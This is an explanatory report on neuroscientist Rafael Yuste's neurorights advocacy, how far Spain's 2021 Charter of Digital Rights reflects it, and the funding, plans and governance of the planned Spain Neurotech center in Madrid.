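# Rafael Yuste and Spain's neurotechnology policy: the Charter of Digital Rights and the Spain Neurotech center

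## Who is Rafael Yuste, and what does he want governments to do?

Rafael Yuste, born in Madrid in 1963, is a Spanish-American neuroscientist who directs the NeuroTechnology Center at Columbia University in New York. His laboratory develops neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or change the activity of the nervous system. It works on ways to watch groups of neurons at work in living animals and to switch chosen neurons on with light. Yuste also campaigns for "neurorights", proposed legal protections for the brain and for the data that neurotechnology devices collect from it.

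Spain has taken up both. The government's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights, which is not itself legally binding, includes provisions on neurotechnology. The Spanish state, Madrid's regional government and the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, where Yuste studied medicine, have also set up a public body to run a planned national center, Spain Neurotech.

### From Madrid to the BRAIN Initiative

Yuste trained as a doctor at the Universidad Autónoma and at Madrid's Fundación Jiménez Díaz hospital. In the interview *Rafael Yuste* (2023), published by CNIC, Spain's national center for cardiovascular research, he recalled a psychiatry rotation when he needed bodyguards to interview some patients with schizophrenia. One of them was highly intelligent, and Yuste wondered whether a doctor who could see what was going on in that brain might find a switch to turn. *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (Yuste,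 2017), his memoir of the period, gives more weight to two summers in Cambridge in the laboratory of the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner. British science was facing cuts, and Brenner told him to go to the United States for his doctorate. He went in 1987 and has worked there since.

At Rockefeller University in New York, Yuste looked for a way to see many neurons fire at once. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, so a dye whose glow depends on calcium makes the activity visible under a microscope. In December 1988 he stained every neuron in a slice of developing rat cortex. Soon afterwards, his films of these slices showed cells blinking on their own. His supervisor, Larry Katz, blamed an old lamp. Yuste added tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks the channels neurons need to fire, and the blinking stopped, which ruled out the lamp. Calcium imaging of neural circuits became his thesis.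 He spent four years at Bell Labs combining calcium imaging with the newly invented two-photon microscope, then joined Columbia in 1996.

Yuste's part in American science policy began in September 2011 at a meeting at Chicheley Hall, an English country house. He proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Several participants objected that this was impossible, was too expensive, or would produce more data than anyone could handle. That evening, he and four others, including the geneticist George Church, drafted a proposal and sent it to the White House science office. A year and a half of meetings followed before President Obama announced what became the BRAIN Initiative, a federal program to develop tools for studying the brain.

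Columbia's NeuroTechnology Center, in its profile *Rafael Yuste*, credits him with leading the group that first proposed the program, as he does in his own account. An independent committee under the neuroscientists Cori Bargmann and Bill Newsome set its goals. Yuste, who did not design or run the program, admits he was sad to be left behind. He writes that he did not apply for its grants, to avoid seeming self-serving, though he later sat on an advisory committee. According to Yuste, by 2017 the program had funded more than 400 laboratories and awarded or committed close to $2 billion. *Most prominent challenges in translational neuroscience and strategic solutions* reports substantial cuts to its funding since then and the prospect of more.

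Yuste told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers have reached the original goal in hydra, a tiny freshwater animal, and in zebrafish larvae. In the CNIC interview, he separates recording from understanding. He compares the situation to genetics, where scientists sequenced a genome well before anyone could explain what it does.

### Recording brain activity and altering it

Much of the policy debate concerns brain–computer interfaces, devices that let a computer read signals from the brain, send signals to it, or both. Some require surgery to place electrodes inside the skull. Others are worn on the head like a helmet or headband. Most countries treat these wearable devices as consumer goods, not medical devices, according to *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, a 2021 article by Yuste and two human rights lawyers, Genser and Herrmann, one of them still in training.

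*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment in which volunteers decided whether to add or subtract two numbers and kept the decision to themselves for a few seconds. From recordings of brain activity during the delay, the scientists could tell which operation a volunteer had chosen 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the volunteers were choosing between just two options, which the experimenters had fixed in advance.

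Artificial intelligence matters because nobody can look at a raw brain recording and see a word or an intention. Researchers train a decoding program on recordings made while they know what a person is seeing, saying or planning. The program learns the patterns that go with each and looks for them in new recordings, so better learning methods can extract more from the same signals. By 2023 Yuste could point to teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, that had decoded speech through sensors implanted in patients who could not communicate.

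The best example of altering brain activity comes from his own laboratory. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained thirsty mice to lick a water spout when they saw one striped pattern on a screen and to hold back when they saw another. In trained mice, the "lick" pattern reliably activated the same small group of neurons in the visual cortex, about 14 on average. The team used a statistical model to find the neurons most likely to set off the rest of the group, and stimulated them with a laser. Activating two of these neurons helped the mice respond to faint patterns. Stimulating the same two could also make a mouse lick with no pattern on the screen, provided the whole group fired. Stimulating unrelated neurons made performance worse.

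In announcing the result, the Columbia Data Science Institute wrote that the mice behaved as if they were hallucinating the stripes. That is an inference from their licking, since a mouse cannot report what it sees. The procedure required viruses to make the neurons respond to light, a thinned patch of skull to see through, and about two weeks of training on a single task. Luis Carrillo-Reid, the lead author, said in the same announcement that treatments for patients were still far off. The stimulators that doctors already implant for Parkinson's disease are much cruder because they act on a large volume of unidentified neurons.

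Yuste told CNIC that scientists will be able to do in people what they can do in mice today, and that the law should protect brain activity before that happens. The mouse experiment supports the claim that a few well-chosen neurons can drive a learned behavior. But it doesn't show when scientists could do the same in people, and much of the urgency of his case depends on that timing.

### From four priorities to five rights

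The proposal grew out of a workshop at Columbia in May 2017, which Yuste organized with the philosopher Sara Goering. The participants called themselves the Morningside Group, after the campus, and included neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers, with representatives from Google and the brain-device start-up Kernel. That November they published their recommendations in *Nature*. The paper, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), covers their concerns about privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias.

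Their privacy recommendations were the most specific. They said neural data, obtained by measuring a person's nervous system, should stay private unless the person explicitly agrees to share it, and governments should strictly regulate its sale, perhaps with laws like those against selling organs. On identity, the group cited a man who had used a brain stimulator to treat depression for seven years and could no longer tell whether his behavior came from the device, the illness or himself. They wanted consent forms to cover effects on mood and personality as well as the risks of surgery. They also wanted an international convention to define prohibited uses. They asked for limits on enhancement, especially in armies, but warned that outright bans could push a technology underground. To reduce bias, they wanted the likely users of a device to have a say in its design.

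By 2021 the four priorities had become five rights. Yuste and colleagues separated identity from agency, which they also call free will, and kept the other three. The bigger change was in legal status. In *Nature* the group had used the word "neurorights" for identity and agency, and had left each government to turn the wider recommendations into policy after public debate. Four years later even the advice on biased algorithms had become a proposed human right.

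| Right | What it would protect | Example of what it would forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | A person's control over who sees their neural data | A headset maker would need the wearer's explicit consent before passing on recordings to an advertiser |
| Personal identity | A person's mental integrity and sense of self | A clinic would have to warn patients that a brain stimulator may change their personality |
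| Free will | A person's control over their own decisions | A company could not stimulate a customer's brain to create a preference for its product |
| Fair access to enhancement | A just distribution of devices that improve memory, senses or other abilities | A government that allowed memory implants would need rules to keep them from going only to the rich |
| Protection from bias | Equal treatment by programs that interpret neural data | An employer could not reject applicants through software that misreads the brain data of one group |

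Yuste founded the organization behind the list, the NeuroRights Foundation, with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer and co-author of the 2021 article. Yuste is the foundation's chair, according to *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (Columbia News, 2022). The foundation lobbies governments and the United Nations, works with companies on an ethical code, and tries to explain the technology to the public.

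### The other list of 2017, and a lawyer's objection

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno published their own proposal before Yuste's group did, in April 2017, a month before the Columbia workshop. They also named four items, but presented them as rights from the start: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity.

Mental privacy is on both lists. Ienca and Andorno took cognitive liberty from earlier legal scholars and define it as the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, which is close to Yuste's right to free will. Psychological continuity protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes made without consent, so it resembles his right to personal identity. Mental integrity has no exact match, although the foundation mentions it in defining identity. For Ienca and Andorno, someone violates mental integrity by directly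 manipulating a person's neural signals without consent and causing harm. Hijacking a patient's implant and injuring him would qualify, but changing his tastes without hurting him would violate psychological continuity instead.

Ienca and Andorno's list has nothing on fair access or algorithmic bias. Those are the most distinctive items on Yuste's list, and they would require a state to distribute benefits and supervise software as well as prevent intrusion. The lists also differ in strictness. Ienca and Andorno doubt that mental privacy should be absolute. They see a case for compulsory scans under a court warrant when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, though they worry about forced self-incrimination. Yuste told CNIC that brain activity should be "sacrosanct". The two sides later began to collaborate, and the NeuroRights Foundation lists Ienca as a member of its academic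 network and the 2017 paper among the articles on which the network's work is based. Since both lists cover mental privacy, a law that protects it is not enough to show Yuste's influence.

Some legal scholars think this approach is mistaken. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) examined the five rights as then presented by the NeuroRights Initiative, Yuste's group at Columbia, and concluded that nobody should adopt them. He found only brief statements on a website and in interviews, with no analysis of where current law fails. He argues that human rights are abstract so that they can cover cases their drafters never imagined, and that each unnecessary addition devalues the rest. He also warns that strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research. Yuste and colleagues had noted that the official interpretation of the right to privacy in the main UN treaty on civil and political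 rights does not discuss the privacy of thoughts. But that omission is weak evidence that a court would refuse to protect it, so Bublitz's argument is stronger here.

The NeuroRights Foundation has since moved partway toward his position. In 2021 Yuste and his co-authors wrote that new human rights needed to be created. The foundation now states in a note on its *Mission* page that neurorights "are not new human rights" and that they rest on existing treaties or on further interpretation of them. Its home page still calls for a "novel protection framework". Whether neurorights are new rights matters in practice to governments, because reinterpreting existing rights and backing them with ordinary legislation is much easier than adding an article to a constitution.

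### Legal protection and public money

Yuste asks governments for two things, the first of which is national and international law to protect neurorights. He and his colleagues want the UN to appoint an expert commission, then write neurorights into a treaty and perhaps create an agency to oversee them. National laws would serve as precedents, and Chile provided the earliest. Its Senate had approved a constitutional amendment and a separate neuroprotection bill by the time of the 2021 article, and Yuste told CNIC in 2023 that the amendment had passed unanimously.

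The second is investment in research. He argues that neuroscience lacks the instruments to see how circuits produce thought, and that patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease will have to wait until those instruments are built. In the same interview, he said the economic promise of the BRAIN Initiative was what convinced Congress.

Yuste sees no contradiction in asking governments to both fund neurotechnology and regulate it, and compares neuroscientists to the physicists who built the first nuclear reactor and then warned of the danger. But as Bublitz points out, tight control of neural data could slow the research he wants governments to fund. Both requests also become more persuasive the faster people believe the technology is moving, so Yuste, a leading authority on its speed, has an interest in what people believe about it.

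Spain was a natural place to try both. Yuste had kept his ties there. The Columbia Data Science Institute lists him as a visiting researcher at Madrid's Cajal Institute since 1997, and since 2019 he has spent several weeks a year at a physics center in San Sebastián. The government was already drafting a general charter of digital rights and could add neurotechnology to it without amending the constitution. For the research, the partners plan to build Spain Neurotech on the Cantoblanco campus of his old university.

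## What does Spain's 2021 Charter say about neurotechnology, and how much of it is Yuste's?

The Charter of Digital Rights is a government declaration with 28 articles, on subjects from net neutrality to what happens to a person's online accounts after death. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented it on July 14, 2021, according to *La carta española de derechos digitales*, a student thesis by Moyano Herruzo. Article XXVI, on neurotechnology, touches on all five of Yuste's neurorights but grants none of them, because it only lists reasons for which parliament may legislate. Yuste is not among the experts the government thanked for their work on the Charter.

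### Article XXVI, clause by clause

The official text is the Gobierno de España's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021). Under the first paragraph of Article XXVI, the law may regulate the conditions, limits and guarantees for implanting neurotechnologies in people or using them on people. Such a law would aim to:

- (a) guarantee each person's control over their own identity;
- (b) guarantee self-determination, sovereignty and freedom in making decisions;
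- (c) keep data about a person's brain processes confidential and secure, and give that person full ownership and control of them;
- (d) regulate human–machine interfaces that could affect physical or mental integrity;
- (e) ensure that incomplete, unwanted, unknown or biased data, programs or information do not influence decisions and processes based on neurotechnology.

Under the second paragraph, the law may protect dignity, equality and non-discrimination by regulating neurotechnologies that go beyond therapy and aim to enhance people's cognitive or other abilities. The government did not ban enhancement or promise anyone access to it. A future parliament could cite the paragraph in support of a ban, a licensing system or a public subsidy.

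Under Article XXVI, Parliament "may" regulate neurotechnology but does not have to, and it already had that power before 2021. The article gives patients and headset buyers nothing they can rely on in court.

Two other articles have firmer wording. Under Article XXI, research in fields such as neuroscience is to guarantee respect for people's dignity, self-determination, privacy and integrity. Under Article XXIII, public authorities will promote universal access to devices developed for therapy or care, which would include medical brain implants but not devices for enhancement.

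### The Charter beside the five neurorights

| Yuste's neuroright | Closest part of Article XXVI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Clause (c) | Adds data security and ownership, but has no rule on consent |
| Personal identity | Clauses (a) and (d) | Does not define identity as a person's sense of self |
| Free will | Clause (b) | Very close |
| Fair access to enhancement | Second paragraph | Allows regulation in the name of equality, without promising access |
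| Protection from bias | Clause (e) | Also covers incomplete, unwanted and unknown information |

The ownership language in clause (c) fits poorly with Yuste's proposals. The Spanish phrase, *pleno dominio y disposición*, comes from property law, and owners can normally sell what they own. A law that followed the clause literally could let people sell their brain recordings, and Yuste's group had wanted governments to restrict such sales.

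Clause (d) is closer to Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity, although Yuste has since used that name for his right to identity. The enhancement paragraph and clause (e) are closer to Yuste's list, because they deal with fair access and bias, which Ienca and Andorno's list does not include. This overlap is the best evidence in the Charter's text that the drafters knew his group's work. The evidence from bias is not conclusive, because the drafters could have taken the idea from the Charter's article on artificial intelligence, which also deals with discrimination.

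### How the government drafted it

The State Secretariat for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), then part of the economy ministry, set up an expert group coordinated by Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo. In November 2020, SEDIA opened the group's draft to public consultation. In an introduction to the draft, SEDIA's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), officials wrote that the Charter would not be legally binding and did not seek to discover new fundamental rights. They added in a footnote that the group's members did not necessarily agree with every proposal.

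The consultation draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), was stronger on neurotechnology than the final Charter. In the draft, the law "shall" regulate the use of neurotechnology and "shall" regulate enhancement. Clause (a) described identity as a person's awareness of themselves, which is close to what Yuste means by it, and clause (e) also covered interference with neural connections. By July 2021 the government had changed "shall" to "may" in both places and removed the description of identity and the reference to neural connections.

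The final Charter is softer than the draft in other places too. The draft had a ban on AI systems designed to manipulate people's will where fundamental rights are at stake, and the final article on AI does not. In the introduction, the description of the Charter's aims changed from "descriptive, prospective and prescriptive" to "descriptive, prospective and assertive". The new wording of Article XXVI therefore looks like part of a general legal caution and is little evidence of the government's view of neurotechnology.

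Spain's national bioethics committee had asked for the opposite in a January 27, 2021 report on the draft. The Comité de Bioética de España (2021) welcomed the inclusion of neurotechnology but pointed out that, strictly speaking, the article contained limits on future regulation and no rights. It wanted the government to rewrite the article as a list of rights with guarantees. It also asked for a mention of freedom of thought, an explicit ban on non-therapeutic uses, and a discussion of "dual use", the risk that someone turns a medical technology into a weapon. The government put none of this into the final article.

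On enhancement, at least, the result suits Yuste better than the committee's advice would have. He thinks enhancement is inevitable and wants fair rules for distributing it, which a ban would prevent.

### What part did Yuste have in it?

The Charter's acknowledgments list 18 experts (de la Quadra-Salcedo, five rapporteurs and twelve other members), but not Yuste. Officials from two ministries and the data protection agency also took part.

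His ideas did reach people involved in the process. In arguing for freedom of thought, the bioethics committee imagined a future in which people's mental processes can be decoded and individuals communicate "simply by thinking". This follows a sentence in the 2017 *Nature* paper by Yuste and Goering almost word for word, although the committee did not cite them. The committee also wrote that reaching the subconscious is science fiction in humans but "something we already do with laboratory animals", which reads more like a neuroscientist's wording than an ethics committee's. Moisés Barrio, one of the Charter's five rapporteurs, quotes the same *Nature* sentence, with credit, in *Los neuroderechos como derechos 6G* (2024), an article for the magazine *Telos*. He wrote it three years after the Charter came out, so the quotation does not show what he had read while drafting the Charter.

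Yuste's testimony to a Spanish Senate committee in December 2024 counts against a direct role in writing the Charter (Senado, 2024). He described his and his foundation's work on laws in Chile, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, Colorado and California. On Spain, he said that several initial contacts about regulation had not produced results. He never mentioned the Charter. He may have left it out because it is not a law, but if he had helped write it, he would have had good reason to mention it to Spanish legislators.

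Later descriptions make the connection look closer. Commentators freely apply the word "neurorights" to Article XXVI, which does not contain it. Cotino Hueso (2024), in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a course text for lawyers, discusses the article under the heading "health, data and neurorights". In its timeline *NeuroRights in Spain*, the Neurorights Foundation describes the Charter as "incorporating neurorights" and dates its "public presentation" to December 22, 2022. This can't be the launch, which was 17 months earlier. The foundation gives the same date for the official unveiling of the national neurotechnology center, so the government may have presented the Charter again at that event. Even the foundation does not credit Yuste with drafting any of the Charter.

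An official could still have consulted Yuste informally, but the drafters more likely borrowed from a debate that his group had helped start and whose main texts were public.

### Legal force and existing law

The government states in the Charter's introduction that the document "no tiene carácter normativo", meaning it does not lay down legal rules. It is meant to suggest principles and policies for applying existing rights to digital life. Article XXVII guarantees people access to the courts, but only under legislation already in force. In Article XXVIII, which was not in the draft, the government commits to taking appropriate measures, within its powers, to make the Charter effective.

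In one such measure, published in the official gazette, the BOE (2024), the state digital agency Red.es and a group of universities and foundations agreed to promote the Charter and create an observatory of digital rights. A Spanish guide to the use of neural data acknowledges this agreement, and its contents page lists the Charter under regulatory proposals and soft law, separately from Spain's data-protection statutes.

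Those statutes already provide much of what clause (c) describes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 cover any information about an identifiable person, including a brain recording stored under a customer's name. A company that holds such a recording must have a legal basis, explain what the recording is for, keep it secure and generally let the customer see it. In many cases it must also erase the recording if the customer asks. The GDPR has stricter rules for certain kinds of data, including health data, and these clearly apply to a hospital's recordings of a patient with epilepsy. It is less clear whether they apply to data from a headband that rates its wearer's concentration, and a specific law on neural data could make a difference there.

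The devices are also partly regulated. Velasco Caballero (2025), in *Neurotecnología, neuroética y neuroderecho*, places the helmets, electrode nets and headbands that help people with speech difficulties under health law and the law on scientific research. He treats products for home use separately, and their regulation depends on what they do. EU rules on medical devices cover equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields, even if the maker claims no medical purpose, but they may not cover devices that only record brain activity.

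Yuste told the Senate that he had worked with Spain's data protection agency on a plan to amend the GDPR to protect brain data. The plan failed because every EU country would have to agree, which could take another 15 years. European law already gives these data ordinary protection, though his account gives the impression that it leaves them unprotected. The amendment would have given them the stricter kind, which is useful but a much smaller change than protecting them for the first time.

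### The argument over new rights

The bioethics committee's report contains the clearest Spanish statement of the case against new rights. Much of that case matches Bublitz's objections, but the report adds that a declaration may be worth little if nobody can enforce it. The counterargument is that someone has to adapt the law to new circumstances, and an elected parliament has a better claim to do so than judges. The committee took a middle position modeled on data protection, where legislators created the right to object to fully automated decisions and courts developed the "right to be forgotten" from individual cases.

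The committee also worried that a right meant to restrain neurotechnology could end up promoting it, because people who want no limits on technology also appeal to rights, above all to freedom. This worry applies to Yuste's list more than to most, because his right to fair access to enhancement assumes that enhancement will go ahead. He accepts that assumption openly, and told the senators that humans have always made tools to extend their abilities and that the question is who will decide who gets them.

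Herrán Ortiz, a civil-law scholar at the University of Deusto, asks in *A vueltas con los neuroderechos* (2023) whether new rights of this kind are a necessity or a whim. Yuste's best evidence that they are needed comes from Chile. A Chilean relied on his country's constitutional amendment to sue an American company that sold a headset for recording brain activity, and Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered the company to delete his data. Yuste presents this as the first judgment of its kind. But a customer in Spain can already ask for the deletion of personal data under the GDPR, so the case is better evidence of a gap in Chilean law than of a need for new rights in Spain.

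He also cited his foundation's review of 30 North American neurotechnology companies. All 30 claimed ownership of their users' brain data, and 29 reserved the right to share it with third parties. The review shows that companies will claim whatever rights they can where the law is weak, but not that the same contracts would be valid in Europe.

At the Senate hearing, two legislators raised the problem of vagueness. Mario Zubiaga, of a left-wing pro-independence group, asked what a right to free will would protect when philosophers disagree about whether free will exists, and whether a person could freely choose to give it up. Yuste had earlier offered a practical definition, that a person's own brain should make their decisions without influence from external neurotechnology. This definition avoids the philosophical dispute but needs an exception for patients who want a device to change their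 behavior, such as those given brain stimulators for severe addiction.

Javier Márquez, of the conservative People's Party, questioned whether consent can protect anyone who doesn't know what a device reveals. He gave the example of a worker whose employer proposes a headset to reduce fatigue. The worker may be afraid to refuse, and the employer may not know where the data go. Márquez then asked whether it would be better to regulate the technologies than to proclaim rights. Yuste agreed about consent, but answered that technologies change too fast to regulate one by one, whereas basic rights set a direction that all of them must follow. The worker's case is difficult for him, though, because even with a general right to mental privacy, somebody would still have to write the rule on what employers may ask for.

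When senators asked what Spain should do, Yuste's proposals were more modest than his talk of human rights suggests. His father, once a lawyer for the Spanish parliament, had told him to forget about amending the constitution. Yuste suggested adding a definition of neural data to the data-protection law and giving them the protection that sensitive data already have, which most critics of neurorights could accept. Another option he gave was to follow a Chilean bill and treat all neurotechnology as medical, so that health regulators would have to approve every device. This would be a much greater burden on companies, since even a meditation headband would need approval.

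### What followed the Charter

In 2023 Spain raised neurorights at the European level. According to the Neurorights Foundation, Yuste took part in the unveiling of a Valencia Declaration on neurorights on February 24 and in an event in Brussels, hosted by Spain and the EU, on October 10. Two weeks later Spain, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, presented the León Declaration. The foundation says this declaration includes neurorights but does not credit Yuste with a role in the text. At home, the declarations fitted a policy of both promoting and restraining the industry. Mobile World Capital (2023), a technology foundation that later joined the agreement on the observatory, describes Spain as building a neurotechnology sector around "technological humanism" and cites the Charter as part of the same approach.

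The Spanish parliament's science office, Oficina C, published a report on neurotechnology and neurorights in January 2024. Yuste told the Senado that members of the lower house had invited him and others, through the office, to a morning of discussion that February. He said that everyone there had agreed Spain should do something, but that as far as he knew nothing had happened since.

The first attempt at binding rules came from Cantabria, a small region on the northern coast, whose government proposed a digital health law with provisions on neural data in mid-2025. *El País* described it as the first European law to protect neurorights, and Yuste shared the headline online, calling it the first European "neurodata bill". He had a connection with the region's health-law circles, though that does not make him an author of the bill. The UIMP (2025), a university that holds summer courses in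 Santander, scheduled him to give a keynote on neurorights on June 24 at its annual meeting on patients' rights. The regional health department co-organized the next year's meeting, according to IDIVAL's *Experts at the UIMP agree on the need for a digital transformation* (2026).

More than a year later, the bill had become a dispute over patients' data. In September, Redacción Médica's *Cantabria se adelanta a la sanidad digital con una ley* (2026) reported that the bill was meant to let technology improve care without replacing the relationship between patients and professionals. In October, a campaign group for public health care warned that it would expose patients' medical histories to private companies. *Un informe advierte que la Ley de Salud Digital de Cantabria expone* (Agüero, 2026) reported that the group threatened to seek a constitutional challenge if the regional parliament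 passed the bill unchanged. The group cannot bring one itself, because Spain reserves that power for certain public authorities and groups of at least 50 national legislators.

The bill had not passed by mid-October 2026. On November 4, the regional health minister still cited it as an example of how Cantabria was preparing for digital medicine, according to El Cántabro's *Pascual* (2026). In *Arranca el curso político en el Parlamento de Cantabria*, Agüero (2026) counted eleven laws for the chamber to deal with before it closes in April 2027 for regional elections.

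## What is Spain Neurotech, and has it been built?

Spain Neurotech is a neurotechnology center planned at Yuste's old university. The consortium that will run it was legally established on December 27, 2024, and its three members have promised €200 million over 14 years. There is no clear sign that the center had opened any laboratory or had a scientific director by early December 2026. Yuste led the team that wrote the scientific program. A local newspaper has called him the center's director, but the founding documents give him no post.

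### From an AI strategy to a signature

The center began as part of Spain's AI policy. The government approved a national AI strategy on December 2, 2020, according to the agreement that created the consortium, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2024* (2025). One of the strategy's 30 measures was to create national centers that would combine AI with fields such as neurotechnology, psychology and sociology. The government then included the strategy in its plan for spending the EU's post-pandemic recovery funds, which gave the idea a budget and deadlines.

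On May 4, 2022, the economy ministry invited every region to propose a site jointly with at least one public university. Officials rated Madrid's proposal highest on technical criteria, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 30 de enero de 2025* (2025), which corrects the agreement and replaces its action plan. The resolution does not include the competing proposals or the scores. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist, announced the center that July. His main partner would be the Community of Madrid, led by Isabel Díaz Ayuso of the People's Party, one of his leading opponents.

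Ayuso met Yuste and his team in October 2022 to move the project forward. In Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso se reúne con el investigador Rafael Yuste y su equipo* (2022), the regional government said the center would hire more than 250 scientists and that it expected the consortium to be formed by the end of the year, but this took two years longer.

Ayuso and Yuste met again in New York on October 14, 2023. Periódico Avenida (2023), a local newspaper, described Yuste then as director of the center's program, which he had led with José Carmena, an engineer and neuroscientist at Berkeley, and Álvaro Pascual-Leone, a neurologist at Harvard. When three regional ministers took Yuste to visit an Alzheimer's center on December 27, 2023, Periódico Avenida called him "director de Spain Neurotech". The partners did not sign the agreement until December 27, 2024, so the institution did not yet exist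 at the time of the visit.

The Comunidad de Madrid (2024) announced the consortium's creation on December 18, 2024. Nine days later, science minister Diana Morant signed for the state, the regional education minister signed for Ayuso, and the rector signed for the university.

### Who pays, and how far the money goes

The state is to contribute €120 million, the Community of Madrid €78 million and the university €2 million. La Moncloa (2024), the prime minister's office, announced that €40 million of the state's share would come from the recovery plan immediately after the signing. The other €80 million is spread over 2026 to 2037, at no more than €8 million a year.

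The region owed €3 million at the signing and €10 million in 2025, which it could pay by handing over the center's building. It then pays €8 million a year until 2030, followed by amounts that shrink every year or two, ending with €1 million in 2037. The university pays no cash. It lends a fifth of the working time of 13 academics, which the partners value at €1.95 million, and some offices.

The action plan has a budget for its first three years, which are numbered rather than dated. The payments match 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the first year had less than a week left when the partners signed.

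| € million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, including the building | 43.0 | 10.2 | 11.4 |
| Building, works and equipment | 0 | 31.2 | 18.8 |
| Running costs | 0.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Balance at the end of the year | 42.7 | 17.0 | 2.3 |

Equipment spending of €36.2 million over two years accounts for most of the fall in the balance. The €2.3 million left at the end of 2026 would cover about four months of running costs at that year's rate. These are projections, and a center that started late would still have much of its money.

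Spain Neurotech might receive less than the announced €200 million. The partners describe that budget as a maximum, and the state and the region can skip a year's cash payment if the consortium has enough to meet its needs. They also review their contributions every three years and can reschedule them.

Salaries are a bigger problem in the long run. The full planned staff would cost €15.8 million a year. From 2026 onward, the partners' combined contributions stay below that figure, coming close in 2030 and falling to about €9 million by 2037. The ministry's money is also only for capital spending, which includes research projects but not ordinary running costs. The center would need grants, private donors or income from licenses well before 2038, when the partners expect it to support itself. They budgeted €200,000 of such income for 2026.

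### The planned laboratories

The headquarters would be the Zenit building, a new six-story block on the Cantoblanco campus. The building was designed for technology start-ups and has 4,500 square meters of laboratory space. Its neighbors include the Severo Ochoa molecular biology center and the national biotechnology center, according to Periódico Avenida. The plan has three areas: basic neurotechnology, applied neurotechnology, and ethics and society.

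The basic area is the largest, with about 150 researchers in 15 groups. Three of its six laboratories would do experiments. One would develop ways to image the nervous system, another would stimulate neurons with electronic and magnetic devices, and a third would design molecules that show or change what cells do. The other three would be computational. Their researchers would look for the procedures by which brains process information and try to use them in AI, analyze recordings from animals and people, and write software for brain–computer interfaces. The plan emphasizes "closed-loop" interfaces, which read a person's brain activity and adjust the stimulation in response.

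The applied area would have about 90 people. About 50 researchers would develop treatments for conditions such as Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and depression by acting directly on the circuits involved. A small outpatient clinic could run phase 1 trials, the first tests of a treatment in people. The area would also have a licensing office and a start-up incubator, which would give each company €100,000 a year for a year or two.

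The press releases' figure of more than 250 scientists is close to the plan's total of about 255 full-time equivalents. It does not conflict with the figure of 150 researchers, which covers only the basic area. However, it overstates the number of scientists, because the 90 people in the applied area include about 20 entrepreneurs passing through the incubator, and the salary table has only 206 research posts, including the directors and department heads.

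The program reflects its three designers more clearly than anything in the Charter of Digital Rights reflects Yuste. Their universities, Columbia, Harvard and Berkeley, would coordinate an international network, and the incubator would copy Berkeley's SkyDeck. The Basque NanoNeuro Network, one of the Spanish groups due to become an associated unit, held a symposium in July 2025 that Yuste co-hosted, according to his Bluesky feed.

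The partners seem to have assembled the plan in a hurry. The corrected version provides for seven departments, but names six and budgets for eight department heads. It gives the center 5% of each start-up in the incubator, while the agreement sets a minimum of 10%. Its section on publicity lists explaining the importance of space technology to the public as a goal, which was presumably left over from another agency's plan.

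### Building the tools and proposing the rules

Under Article 4 of its statutes, the consortium is to develop experimental tools "para alterar la actividad del sistema nervioso en seres humanos" (to alter the activity of the nervous system in humans) and to propose regulations and ethical rules for new technologies.

The second task would fall mainly to the ethics and society area, which would have a laboratory of about ten independent researchers. The plan suggests topics for them that match Yuste's five neurorights, in the same order. It also mentions research on how these technologies affect people physically and psychologically, which could test some of the claims behind the neurorights. The laboratory's topics are only examples, though, so a future director could change them.

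Putting ethicists and engineers in the same building makes sense because the ethicists can learn what a device does and examine it while its designers can still change it. But the center would own patents on the devices and shares in companies that sell them, so it would have a financial interest in the rules it proposed. The scientific director would propose the heads of both the ethics department and the departments whose work the ethicists study, and the statutes provide for no separate board to protect the ethicists' independence. Parliament and regulators could reject the rules, since the consortium can only propose them, but they would need advice from people with no stake in the center.

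The Universidad Autónoma de Madrid has been preparing for this legal work, which its lawyers could begin without waiting for laboratories. According to the action plan, the university joined the group behind Spain's observatory of digital rights partly to prepare for Spain Neurotech. Its proposal for a separate legal research center cites its direct involvement in creating Spain Neurotech and its work on applying the Charter to neurorights.

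### Who chooses the scientific director?

The Governing Council, the consortium's highest body, appoints and dismisses the scientific director by simple majority. The state's vote counts for 60%, the Community of Madrid's for 39% and the university's for 1%, so the state can outvote the other two combined.

Before the vote, however, an executive committee must evaluate the candidate. It has three members from the state, two from the region and one from the university. This decision must be unanimous, so either the region or the university could refuse to agree. The statutes have no rule for that case. They require the Council to have "heard" the committee, which in Spanish administrative law usually means the opinion is not binding, so the state might be able to go ahead anyway.

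The two smaller partners, the region and the university, could also prevent a vote by staying away, because neither body can meet unless at least one representative of each partner is present. In practice, Sánchez's government would probably need Ayuso's to accept its candidate.

Leaving the director's post empty would delay other decisions, because the Council approves the maximum number of staff, the research departments and their heads on the director's proposal. The Council must also be unanimous on the departments, the investment program and the joint projects, so even the university, with its 1% share, has a veto.

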